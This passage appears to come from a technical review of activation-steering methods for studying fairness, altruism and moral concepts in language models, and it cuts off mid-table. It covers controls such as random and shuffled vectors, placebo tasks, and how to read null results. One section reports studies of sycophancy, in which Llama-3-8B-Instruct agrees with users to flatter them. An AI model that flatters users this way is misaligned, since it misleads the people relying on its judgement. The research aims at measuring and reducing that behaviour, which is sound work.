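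In the dictator game, Qwen gave $15 out of $100 on average without steering and up to $55 at λ = 3. A player who wants equal payoffs never gives more than $50, so this vector looks more like altruism than equality. It also made Qwen cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma. A push towards larger numbers would not easily explain that result, because the game asks for a choice between two actions. This vector is therefore a better candidate for a social preference than the one built from Llama's dictator game. However, each study tested only one small model, and Sun and Zhang report no comparison with a random vector.

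Negative steering had weaker effects. Gifts fell slightly as λ decreased to −2, but at lower values, offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang take this as a sign that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so that reducing one doesn't increase the other. The small initial fall is weak evidence for this, because a model that gives $15 can't give much less. The later rise is more interesting, but Qwen's answers also became less coherent under strong steering in either direction. The rise may therefore be noise, since random choices average about $50. The spread of the gifts at λ = −5 would help show whether it is.

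Their prompt experiment gives a better reason to doubt that selfishness and altruism lie on a single scale. In one model, answers without any instruction had about the same altruism ratings and projections onto the vector as answers with a self-interested instruction. In Llama, the "generous" prompt hardly differed from the neutral one. Subtracting selfish activations from generous ones may therefore capture mostly selfishness in Llama and mostly altruism in the other model, even though a researcher would give both vectors the same name.

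### When words and choices come apart

Sun and Zhang scored Qwen's explanations of its decisions separately from the amounts. In the dictator game, Qwen used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer at λ = −3 and 0.02 times at λ = 3, while its use of "kind" rose from zero to 1.1 times per answer. The gifts also changed, in line with the explanations.

The altruism rating and the amount paid matched less closely in a game where the model had earlier cost the other player $100 and could now pay compensation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 5, the rating tripled while the payment rose by only half. In a trust game with a partner who had previously kept everything, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector produced answers that GPT-4.1-mini rated as more forgiving, but Qwen invested less. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended sending a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it was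 more likely to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and to point out what a larger investment could earn.

A researcher who read only the explanations would have thought the forgiveness vector worked. The ratings are also somewhat circular, because GPT-4.1-mini both selected the answers that define the vector and rated the steered answers. The sums of money are the better outcome measure, although GPT-4.1-mini also extracted those from the text.

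In trust games, an investor may send more out of generosity or because it expects a larger return. Sun and Zhang built another vector from texts about how altruistic other people are. It changed Qwen's predictions of the other player's generosity more than the original altruism vector did, so the model represents its own altruism and that of others at least partly separately. The two vectors still overlap, so the rise in Llama's investments from 16.4% to 43.2% might come partly from more optimistic expectations. Asking the steered model how much it expects to get back would be a simple way to check this.

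### Gender bias awareness in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) had already shown that what a signal does can differ from what researchers call it. A few months earlier, the company had shown that amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made its model Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. It then tested whether such steering has predictable effects on benchmarks. It chose 29 features related to social bias and politics, out of millions, and measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes that FairSteer later used.

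Values of λ between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but larger values quickly made it worse. These values aren't comparable with λ in the other studies, which scale their vectors differently. Within that range, raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10%, although the label might suggest it would reduce bias. The same change increased the age-bias score by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active in text about age.

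Features for neutrality gave better results. Setting "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the score for age by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. "Neutrality and impartiality" also reduced bias in all nine categories but slightly lowered accuracy. It may have made Claude decline to choose between two people even when the text contained the answer, as may have happened with FairSteer.

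Steering with a feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Since 50% means no preference between the two sides, the result matches the feature's label, but a user who noticed only the change might describe it as a shift to the right.

### Why a label doesn't predict an effect

Anthropic labelled the features automatically, based on the texts that activated them most. These labels describe a topic but not a position on it. A feature labelled as gender bias may be active both when a text criticises stereotypes and when it repeats them.

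In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus et al. (2024) asked Claude to complete a sentence that begins with someone asking a nurse a question. Without steering, Claude offered some completions with "he" and some with "she". With the gender-bias feature set to 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it digressed to the shortage of men in elementary teaching. Steering the feature made Claude write about gender and work, as its label suggests, but it also introduced the stereotype that nurses are women.

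The effect of steering also depends on the question. For small edits, we can approximate the score gap M between two answers as w · h, where h is the activation and the weights w summarise how the later layers use it. Adding λ times a feature's direction d then changes M by λ(w · d). We can learn what a feature detects from the texts that activate it, but we can't learn w from them, and w differs between questions. Suppose d is (0.8, 0.6), and w is (0.5, 0) for a question about gender and (0.2, 0.6) for one about age. One unit of steering changes the gap by 0.4 for gender and by 0.52 for age, even if no text about age activated the feature.

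Some of these side effects may come from the model's own associations rather than from a badly chosen feature. In Anthropic's tests, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs raised it by 3.9%. Ordinary prompts that did not mention immigration also affected these answers. Durmus et al. report that Claude gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when instructed to support abortion rights in general, and 51.45% of the time when instructed to oppose abortion in general. If two opinions tend to go together in the training text, a perfectly accurate signal for one could still change the other.

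### Moral concepts in newer models

More recent work has steered fairness alongside other moral concepts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3-30B. They used a psychological theory that divides morality into five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they averaged the model's activations over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios about other foundations or mere breaches of convention. They measured the effect of steering by the model's score on a standard moral questionnaire.

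In 68 of the 70 pairs of model and foundation, the score for the intended foundation rose almost linearly with λ. This overstates how regular the effect is, because the team selected the layer for each model by how well its scores followed λ. In four models, the team also combined the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction. These combinations moved the scores at least as much as the original vectors did in 17 of 20 cases.

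The strength of the effect depended heavily on post-training. With steering of the same relative size, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B responded more than three times as strongly as the base version. In the Qwen models, instruction tuning made the response two to four times weaker. So the same amount of steering can affect two models by different amounts, even if both have a direction that deserves the label "fairness".

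Steering also changed the models' answers about personal values and political ideology. Yu and colleagues read this as support for their method, because moral and political views are also related in people. Anthropic had called similar spillovers off-target effects. The right description depends on what the researcher predicted beforehand. A vector that changes political views along with fairness would be poorly suited to testing fairness alone.

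*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked at specificity in OLMo-2 7B, an open model. Removing the direction for one moral foundation damaged text about that foundation more than text about the others, and the difference grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. Adding the direction steered the text towards the foundation. The paper calls these checks preliminary because it didn't compare the edits with ones along random directions.

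Neither study asked the models to divide anything, and the forgiveness vector gives reason not to assume that their decisions would follow their stated views. Yu and colleagues used a questionnaire from the 2023 work that split fairness into equality and proportionality, but the steering experiments treat fairness as one concept. If two people earn $100 together and one of them does 70% of the work, equality gives them $50 each and proportionality gives them $70 and $30. A direction that raises a general fairness score could lead to either split.

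## Checking that the effect comes from the intended concept

A vector labelled "fairness" can change a model's decisions for reasons unrelated to fairness. Any vector of that size might disrupt the model enough to change its answers. The vector may also encode a related concept, such as agreeing with whatever the user wrote. It may produce activations that no real prompt would produce, or leave the model unable to do the task, so the changed decisions are mistakes. These explanations need different controls, and a vector can pass one and fail another.

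### Random vectors of equal length

To control for general disruption, researchers usually add a random vector of the same length at the same layer and tokens. If random vectors flip as many decisions as the steering vector does, the effect doesn't depend on the steering vector's direction.

One random vector is a poor baseline because it can shift the outcome by itself. When Nguyen and Tan removed a random subspace from Gemma, the model rejected every applicant. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a milder case in the open model OLMo, where a random vector at λ = 16 lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points. Steering raised the outcome by 23.7 points in one direction and lowered it by 17.8 in the other compared with that random vector, but the effects were 17.1 and 24.4 points compared with no steering, so the choice of baseline determines which direction looks stronger.

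The number of random vectors also limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of B random vectors have at least as large an effect as the steering vector, the usual estimate of how often chance would produce such a result is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If the researcher compares the steering vector with 20 random vectors, the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or 4.8%, even if the steering vector has a larger effect than all of them. A p-value of 1% requires at least 99 random vectors. The researcher should also report the spread of the random vectors' effects. Some random vectors raise approvals and others lower them, so the average effect can be near zero even if each vector changes many decisions.

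Vectors of equal length can disrupt the model by different amounts, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore adjusts λ for each vector until all of them change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After this matching, a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic moved the gap between the scores of the two possible answers by 4.23. None of 320 random vectors moved it as far, although one in twenty moved it by more than 2.35.

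Random vectors are an easy test to pass because they are almost perpendicular to the steering vector, with a cosine similarity here of typically about 0.014. Luo and colleagues also built 320 vectors from the same contrast pairs as the steering vector, but reversed each pair with a probability of one half. Four of these shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the steering vector. The resulting p-value of 5/321, or 1.6%, was above the 1% threshold the team had set in advance.

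The four shuffled vectors that had a larger effect than the steering vector are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because all four had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and a near-copy of a vector should have a similar effect. Random reversals can leave much of the original direction in place, and a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a similarity above 0.5. Among the shuffled vectors, similarity and effect had a correlation of 0.94, which suggests that the direction matters. Plotting each control's effect against its similarity to the steering vector is more informative than reporting a pass or a fail.

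### Related concepts

A vector that has a larger effect than a random vector may still not represent the intended concept. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, a task's vector had a normalised effect of 0.54 in Qwen, compared with 0.18 for a random vector. But three non-random comparison vectors of the same length scored between 0.61 and 0.67. In Llama, the task's vector scored 0.82, and none of the comparison vectors exceeded 0.09.

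Researchers can test for related concepts with a placebo contrast or a placebo task. For a placebo contrast, they use the same method to compute a vector from pairs that differ in something else, as Tripathy and Buckmann did with names from the same racial group, and scale it to the length of the main vector. For a placebo task, they apply the main vector to decisions that the concept should not affect, such as the reasoning puzzles in the altruism study. This test is stricter when the placebo task closely resembles the real one.

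*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) compared two closely matched behaviours: agreeing to flatter the user and agreeing with a correct statement. Each prompt asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend, stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed. Every topic appeared twice, once with each side of the argument. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably flattering the user, whereas agreeing that the Earth is round is just correct. Before steering, the model agreed 93% of the time on the topics where it flattered users and 96% of the time with correct statements of fact.

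The steering vector was a difference of means between disagreeing and agreeing answers. At λ = 2 it cut flattering agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements by 14% (another part of the paper gives 20%). The vector would have passed an evaluation that measured only flattery. It would also have passed a random-vector control, because its effects on the two kinds of agreement differed by 74.6 points, compared with 7.3 for a random vector. The vector seems to represent disagreement in general, with a larger effect on flattering agreement than on agreement with true statements.

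The model appears to distinguish flattery from factual agreement. Buchan computed the main directions of variation within each, and the two sets of directions overlapped much less than sets computed from random splits of the same data. But the steering vector lay about equally in both sets, so a steering vector can miss a distinction that the model represents.

The result also depended on the prompt's wording. With a neutral prompt and λ = 1, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%, but it fell by only 3% when the prompt asked for a friend's opinion. A placebo task should therefore use several wordings, like the main task.

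A similar test for a fairness norm would include cases in which different treatment is right. If a vector made a model answer "neither group" to every question about representation, the answers would look like a preference for equal treatment on half of the questions and be wrong on the rest.

Researchers also need to check whether steering favours particular answer labels rather than the intended meanings. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, models judged whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). After computing the steering vectors, the researchers changed the labels so that A meant normal, B expected and C taboo. Steering still raised the score gap between the original letters by 3.07, while the gap between the intended meanings fell by 0.97. Both figures are net of the effect of random vectors of equal length. With another dataset of moral judgements, the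 effect mostly followed the meaning, so researchers have to check each task separately.

### Forecasting which side effects to test for

Researchers can't run every placebo task, so it helps to know how common side effects are. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this and tried to predict which side effects would occur. They steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards one of 67 behaviours at a time, such as being concise or thorough, and had another model rate all 67 from 1 to 4. In 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007. A random-vector control would therefore have missed almost all of these side effects.

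In this study, the similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, although researchers often check similarity and assume that dissimilar vectors won't interfere. One reason is that the effects aren't symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results.

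The team's own forecast needs only text written without steering. It uses a matrix W, which predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place, and a probe r, which detects the other behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for adding a vector v is

predicted side effect = r · (Wv)

For example, let v be (1, 0) and r be (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, which suggests that steering will suppress the behaviour. But if the layers in between turn v into (0.2, 0.9), the dot product with r becomes −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so steering should strengthen the behaviour.

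For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its predictions can help researchers choose placebo tasks, but they aren't accurate enough to replace those tasks. The 67 behaviours tested concern how an assistant writes, codes, teaches or refuses, so the method's accuracy for decisions about loans or dividing money is unknown.

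### Comparing edited activations with ordinary ones

An edit may also work only because it creates an activation that the model never produces on its own. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues checked for this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (March 2026). They studied how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its answers to trivia questions, and found a confidence signal at the line break just after the answer. They then changed the signal by steering and by other edits.

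To measure normal variation, the researchers compared pairs of unedited activations at the line break across 3,000 trials. They then compared edited activations with the originals. One unit of λ was 3% of the typical length of an activation.

| Activation at layer 25 | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, middle 90% | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Steered towards high confidence, λ = 2 | 0.999 | 0.96 |
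| Steered towards low confidence, λ = 2 | 0.999 | 1.04 |
| Steered towards high confidence, λ = 5 | 0.992 | 0.91 |
| Steered towards low confidence, λ = 5 | 0.994 | 1.10 |

Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that the edits stayed well within the normal range is true at λ = 2 but not at λ = 5. At λ = 5, the edited activations have normal lengths, but their directions differ from the originals by 6 to 7 degrees, while 95% of ordinary pairs are less than 4 degrees apart.

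As a control, the team also steered at the token after the line break. This shifted the activations by similar amounts but had no effect on confidence. In another test, the team hid the answer from the model, which destroyed its confidence, and then restored the original activation at a single token. Restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

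The control makes general disruption unlikely, but later layers may make little use of the next token regardless of its content. The evidence is stronger because steering moved confidence in both directions, as predicted. The team also replaced the activation at the line break with one the model had computed by itself for another question, and confidence moved towards the level for that question.

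Cosine similarity is a coarse measure here. It is close to 1 for almost any two trials, probably because all the activations share some large components. An edit can therefore be small compared with the whole activation but extreme along the steering direction. A more sensitive check would compare the edited projection with ordinary projections:

z = (h′ · u − μ) / s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the projections in unedited runs. If μ is 2 and s is 0.5, an edited projection of 2.8 gives z = 1.6, which is fairly common. A projection of 6 gives z = 8, which real prompts would almost never produce.

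### Whether the model can still do the task

The simplest check of a model's ability is the share of its answers that are valid. In Buchan's study, this share stayed above 88% up to λ = 2 and fell below 68% at λ = 4. But a model can give a valid "yes" or "no" that doesn't reflect the content of the application, so accuracy matters too.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours. Raj allowed a value of λ only if accuracy on three general benchmarks fell by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, with a margin for sampling error, and then tested the chosen settings on new questions. With the 1-point limit, only 9 of 24 settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 40 of 55 with the 3-point limit and 43 of 56 with the 5-point limit.

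Even in settings that passed these benchmarks under the 3-point limit, accuracy on mathematical word problems fell by about 10 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions and most of the individual drops could be due to chance. A study of lending should therefore test the ability that lending requires, for example by checking that the steered model still prefers the applicant with the better credit score when everything else is equal.

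### Choosing λ without choosing the answer

A researcher who tries many values of λ and reports the one that flips the most decisions has partly chosen the result. A better starting point is the shift that a real change in the prompt produces. For matched prompts A and B and a direction u of length 1, that is

λ₀ = average of (h_B − h_A) · u

If the vector is an unscaled difference of means, λ₀ is 1. Activations differ in size between layers and models, so the researcher should also report the length of the added vector as a share of the typical activation's length. That share was about 40% in the mortgage study at λ = 40, and 6% and 15% in the confidence study.

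Some experiments need a stronger push, for example to test whether a signal could ever matter. In those cases, the researcher should fix λ on separate data before looking at the test set. Raj chose the layer and λ on validation questions and changed nothing afterwards. The average effect was 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the test questions, so choosing the settings this way had barely inflated it.

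The report should still include the whole curve, for positive and negative λ. If f(λ) is the approval rate, two numbers summarise each pair of values:

- Part that depends on the sign: (f(λ) − f(−λ)) / 2
- Part common to both signs: (f(λ) + f(−λ)) / 2 − f(0)

Suppose the approval rate is 50% without steering, 40% at λ = 1 and 30% at λ = −1. The part of the change that depends on the sign of λ is 5 points, and the part common to both directions is −15 points. Most of the change therefore comes from something that steering does in both directions, such as disrupting the model. A large common part isn't always due to disruption, because if a model already approves nearly everyone, its approval rate can fall but hardly rise.

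### A worked case: biased AI judges

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) applied many of these controls to models that grade other models' answers. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored each answer from 1 to 10. The team then added cues that should not affect the score. A note that most reviewers had disliked the answer lowered the average score by 1.56 points from 5.84, and a note that the answer's author was a known extremist lowered it by 0.94. Human raters who compared answers with and without cues of these kinds judged them equally good.

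The team computed a vector for each type of cue from cases in which the cue had changed the score by at least two points. They measured the effect of steering by the Wasserstein distance, W₁, which is the average number of points that scores must move to turn one distribution of scores into another. They then searched a separate set of questions for the λ with the largest effect under two constraints:

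- **Validity:** at least 93% of the steered answers had to be valid scores.
- **Rank order:** the steered scores had to preserve the original ranking of the answers at least as well as the written cue did.

The rank-order constraint distinguishes a biased judge from one that can no longer rank answers by quality. A judge that takes two points off every answer is biased but keeps the answers in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order is preserved and equals 1 when it is unchanged.

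For each bias, the table shows the strongest result for creating it in answers without a cue. All the vectors have length 1, so λ is the length of the push. The first three numerical columns give W₁ in points.

| Cue that the vector imitates | Written cue | Steering | Random vectors | Rank correlation | Valid scores | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims lack citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 94.8% | 62.4 |
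| Reviewers disliked the answer | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 94.8% | 75.8 |
| Author belongs to a disliked group | 1.45 | 2.65 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 96.1% | 58.2 |
| No human has checked the answer | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 100% | 35.5 |
| Shorter wording | 0.61 | 1.46 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 95.8% | 53.0 |
| Careful revision (raises scores) | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 98.6% | 18.4 |

Steering had 6 to 11 times the effect of random vectors of the same length, so general disruption is a poor explanation. For the reviewers' note, vectors for the wrong cue moved scores by 1.38 points on average, compared with 3.43 for the right vector and 0.31 for random ones. The vectors therefore share a component but also differ by type of cue.

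The rule for choosing λ has weaknesses. It selects the value with the largest permitted effect, and steering moved scores about twice as far as the written cues did. The results therefore show what the vectors can do, but not how much they contribute when a real cue is present. The rank-order constraint is also loose for the reviewers' note, because the note itself reduced the rank correlation to 0.51. On the test questions, two vectors fell slightly short of the constraint they had met during selection, with correlations of 0.70 for shorter wording (minimum 0.72) and 0.79 for careful revision (minimum 0.81).

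A more serious doubt is whether the vectors represent bias or just a lower score. The team built them from cases in which the score had changed, and five of the six strongest effects came from steering the last layer, where the model has almost nothing left to compute. A vector that favours the token "3" over "6" would work well there. Random vectors can't rule this out, and the vectors for the wrong cue might lower the score in the same way, only less. A better placebo would be a vector computed from pairs in which one answer is really worse and neither has a cue.

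To undo bias, Xu and colleagues took the answers whose scores a cue had lowered by at least two points and subtracted the vectors from the activations for those answers. The table shows what share of the gap between the biased and original scores this closed.

| Cue | Steering | Steering, tested on held-out cases | Steering, rank correlation of at least 0.85 | Rewriting the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
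| Claims lack citations | 62% | 54% | 42% | 11% |
| Reviewers disliked the answer | 61% | 51% | 38% | 9% |
| No human has checked the answer | 52% | 45% | 45% | 15% |

For the last column, a language model rewrote the text under a general instruction to neutralise it. Steering removed much more of the bias than this rewriting did, and it kept most of its effect on cases that were not used to compute the vector. The best layers were also earlier, between 24 and 29 of 32, which weakens the objection about the last layer.

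However, the judge had scored every answer in this test too low, so an intervention that raised all scores would also have done well. Answers that deserve a low score would be a good control, as true statements were in the sycophancy study. If subtracting the vector raised their scores too, it would be making the judge more lenient rather than fairer.

### What no flips in 32 trials means

A placebo that changes nothing is reassuring only if the sample is large enough. Suppose a researcher adds a placebo vector to 32 approved applications, as many White-name approvals as the mortgage study steered, and none of them flips. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)³². The largest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

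p = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.089

With no flips observed, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 9% at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Getting it below 1% takes 299 trials without a flip, and more if several applications are variants of the same one.

Comparing the race vector with the placebo requires the same caution. If the race vector flips three of the 32 approvals and the placebo flips none, there is a one in eight probability that all three flips would come from the race vector by chance. With five flips against none, the probability is about one in 32.

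### Checklist

- Write down the expected effect of each control before running it.
- Compare the steering vector with at least 99 random vectors of the same length, and report their spread.
- Add a placebo contrast of the same length and a closely related task that the concept should not affect.
- Swap the answer labels and use several wordings.
- Check that edited activations stay within the normal range, especially along the steering direction.
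- Measure valid answers and accuracy on the skill that the decision requires.
- Start from the λ that matches a real change in the prompt, fix any stronger value on separate data, and report the whole curve in both directions.
- Give the number of trials and a confidence limit for every result of "no effect".

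## Interpreting missing, reversed and non-transferring effects

A null result, even one with a tight confidence limit, applies only to the edit tested, at one layer, one token position and one strength. The model may use the representation elsewhere or in another form. Effects that are the reverse of those predicted, or that disappear on a new task, are just as ambiguous. In each case, researchers need a further experiment before they can conclude that a model ignores a protected attribute or a fairness norm.

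### The wrong layer, token or strength

An intervention may have no effect if researchers choose the layer where a probe reads the information best, because the model may use that information at a different layer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes and then swapped activations between images with different counts. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from the token for a single shape with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that token did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on these tokens, yet swapping one could change the answer from 1 to 2.

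Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for gender and race in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. When they asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients were women. They then took the output of one layer's feed-forward network for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted it at the end of the disease's name. This didn't make the patients men at the output's normal size (λ = 1), but at λ = 2 or more every patient was a man. Race was harder to change. Editing one layer had a weaker effect, even at higher λ, and editing up to eleven neighbouring layers together worked better.

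The follow-up test is to repeat the edit at each layer and relevant token at several strengths, then edit several layers at once, and check whether any success holds on new data.

It also helps to check that the edit can change the decision at all. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), steering a model along a direction for pleasure and pain had almost no effect on its choices at steering strengths (λ) between −2 and 2. Steering at the same place along a direction taken from the model's output scores had a large effect, so the experiment could detect one.

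*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result that is harder to interpret. Qwen 2.5 7B had to spot medical cases that needed urgent attention, and it missed 79 of 144. A probe on its activations ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The team clamped 20 sparse autoencoder features associated with danger at layer 14, which corrected none of the 79 misses and introduced no errors among the 65 correct answers. Clamping random features also changed nothing, so the edit may have been too weak to affect any answer, whatever the features represented.

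Another edit, which added the difference between the average activations for caught and missed cases at layer 23, did have an effect. With λ = 10, it corrected 19 misses and spoiled 4 correct answers, whereas with λ = 1 it corrected 5 and spoiled 5. Basu and colleagues see their results as a sign of fundamental limits to this kind of steering, but the contrast between the two edits suggests that the effect depends heavily on the method, the layer and the strength.

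### Later layers that offset the edit

A later layer can also cancel part of an edit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the score gap between the right and wrong answers. The team gradually moved these neurons from their normal values (λ = 0) to the values they would have for the opposite statement (λ = 1). Within this range, the contribution of a later unit r to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

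E_r(λ) = E_r(0) + g_r λ

Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those partly offset the edit. These 52 already worked against the right answer in the unedited model, and did so less as the signal weakened. For example, if a neuron adds 2 to the score gap and a later unit subtracts 0.8 in response, deleting the neuron's signal lowers the gap by only 1.2. The proportions may differ for other units or tasks, because the team chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false" and tested the four models on only this one task.

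The formula also shows why deletion is an unreliable test. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart, a gap of 2. For the true statement, setting the neuron to 0 moves it 5 units, past the false statement's value, so λ = 5/2 = 2.5. For the false statement, setting it to 0 moves the neuron 3 units away from the true statement's value, so λ = −3/2 = −1.5. Deletion reverses the signal in one case and strengthens it in the other, so the average effect could be close to zero.

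To test whether later components offset an edit, a researcher can run the edit at several values of λ and measure the projection onto the direction at each later layer. If the edit fades, the researcher can then hold the later components at their unedited values. If the effect appears only when these components are held fixed, they were cancelling it.

### A second pathway

If two parts of a model carry the same signal and either is enough, removing one changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in GPT-2 Small, where the task is to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Three attention heads, components that copy information between tokens, help to write the name. Removing all three changes the score gap between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing both groups does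 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues' test finds such backups by measuring each component's effect twice:

growth = (effect of removing it after the main components are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

An irrelevant component has little effect whether the main components are present or removed, while a backup becomes important once they are removed. A score that uses both measurements ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model.

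Ahmad and colleagues would dispute the idea that these heads switch on when needed, because they found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small were already opposing the main signal. The disagreement matters little for interpreting a null result, since the first removal understates how much the model uses the signal either way. In a hiring prompt, a simple version of the test is to edit the applicant's name tokens and the last token together, in case information about the name reaches the decision by more than one route.

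### Information left in non-linear form

Removing a direction deletes only what varies along a straight line. Suppose the activations for group A are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for group B are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so their difference of means is zero and gives no direction to remove. But the product of the two numbers is always 1 in group A and −1 in group B, so a later layer could distinguish the groups by computing it.

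*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that non-linear classifiers can still recover a concept after linear removal, and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that protected attributes could partly survive even adversarial removal methods. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a choice between linear removal, which is provable but incomplete, and non-linear removal, which works better but has lacked guarantees. Its proposed method has guarantees, but only under stated conditions.

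The first follow-up is to train a non-linear classifier on the edited activations. If it can still identify the applicant's race, the removal was incomplete, and the null result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use race in its decision. Even then, the model may not use the information that remains. To check, the researcher can replace the whole activation with the one from the counterfactual prompt, which carries the information in every form. If that changes the decision and removing the direction does not, the removal missed information that affects the decision. The whole activation also carries other differences between the prompts, so the two prompts must be closely matched. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out that a removal test has to be selective as well as complete.

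Some null results are convincing because a related experiment on the same model succeeded. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied tiny models trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing that information had almost no effect on performance. Performance collapsed when the single attention link to the most recent unclosed bracket was blocked. This shows that the experiment could detect a variable the models used, which makes it more likely that they did not use nesting depth, at least in linear form.

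### Decisions too far from the threshold

As the mortgage study showed, a low flip rate may only mean that the decisions were far from the threshold, so the average change in the score gap M is a better measure. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to use it. If activations are sums of concept directions, M changes linearly with steering strength, at a rate that doesn't depend on its starting value.

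Another check is to sort the flips by the original M. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) did this for models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. Adding irrelevant text changed the score roughly as M′ = pM + q, which moves the effective threshold from 0 to −q/p. If p = 0.8 and q = −0.4, a "yes" with an original M below 0.5 becomes a "no". In the experiments, flips became rarer as the original M grew. A steering study that finds no flips among borderline applicants and no change in M gives much stronger evidence of no effect than one in which every applicant was far from the threshold.

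### Reading, moving and improving in speech recognition

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, published in September 2026, separates three questions that fairness studies often combine:

1. Can a probe read the attribute from the activations?
2. Does the edit move later activations in the intended direction?
3. Does the affected group get better results, without unacceptable harm to others?

The researchers tested three speech-to-text systems: Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and Wav2Vec2-large. They used recordings from Common Voice, to which volunteers contribute clips, and the Speech Accent Archive, in which every speaker reads the same passage.

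The answer to the first question was mostly yes. On Common Voice, the best probes for the speaker's sex scored between 0.924 and 0.941 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each group equal weight. Guessing would score 0.5. Scores for accent ranged from 0.544 to 0.696 and for age from 0.354 to 0.397, compared with about 0.2 for guessing.

The team then steered clips from a group with more errors towards a group with fewer, using either a difference of means or a probe's weights. After a broad search, they reran 22 selected settings. The error rate fell in 18 of them, but the 95% confidence interval for the change was entirely below zero in only nine, and every reduction was smaller than 0.7 percentage points. The table shows four of the reruns. The middle column gives the share of clips that a probe placed just after the edit assigned to the target group.

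| Model and direction of steering | Assigned to target group | Change in word error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, Spanish speakers → English speakers | 2.78% → 47.22% | −0.684 |
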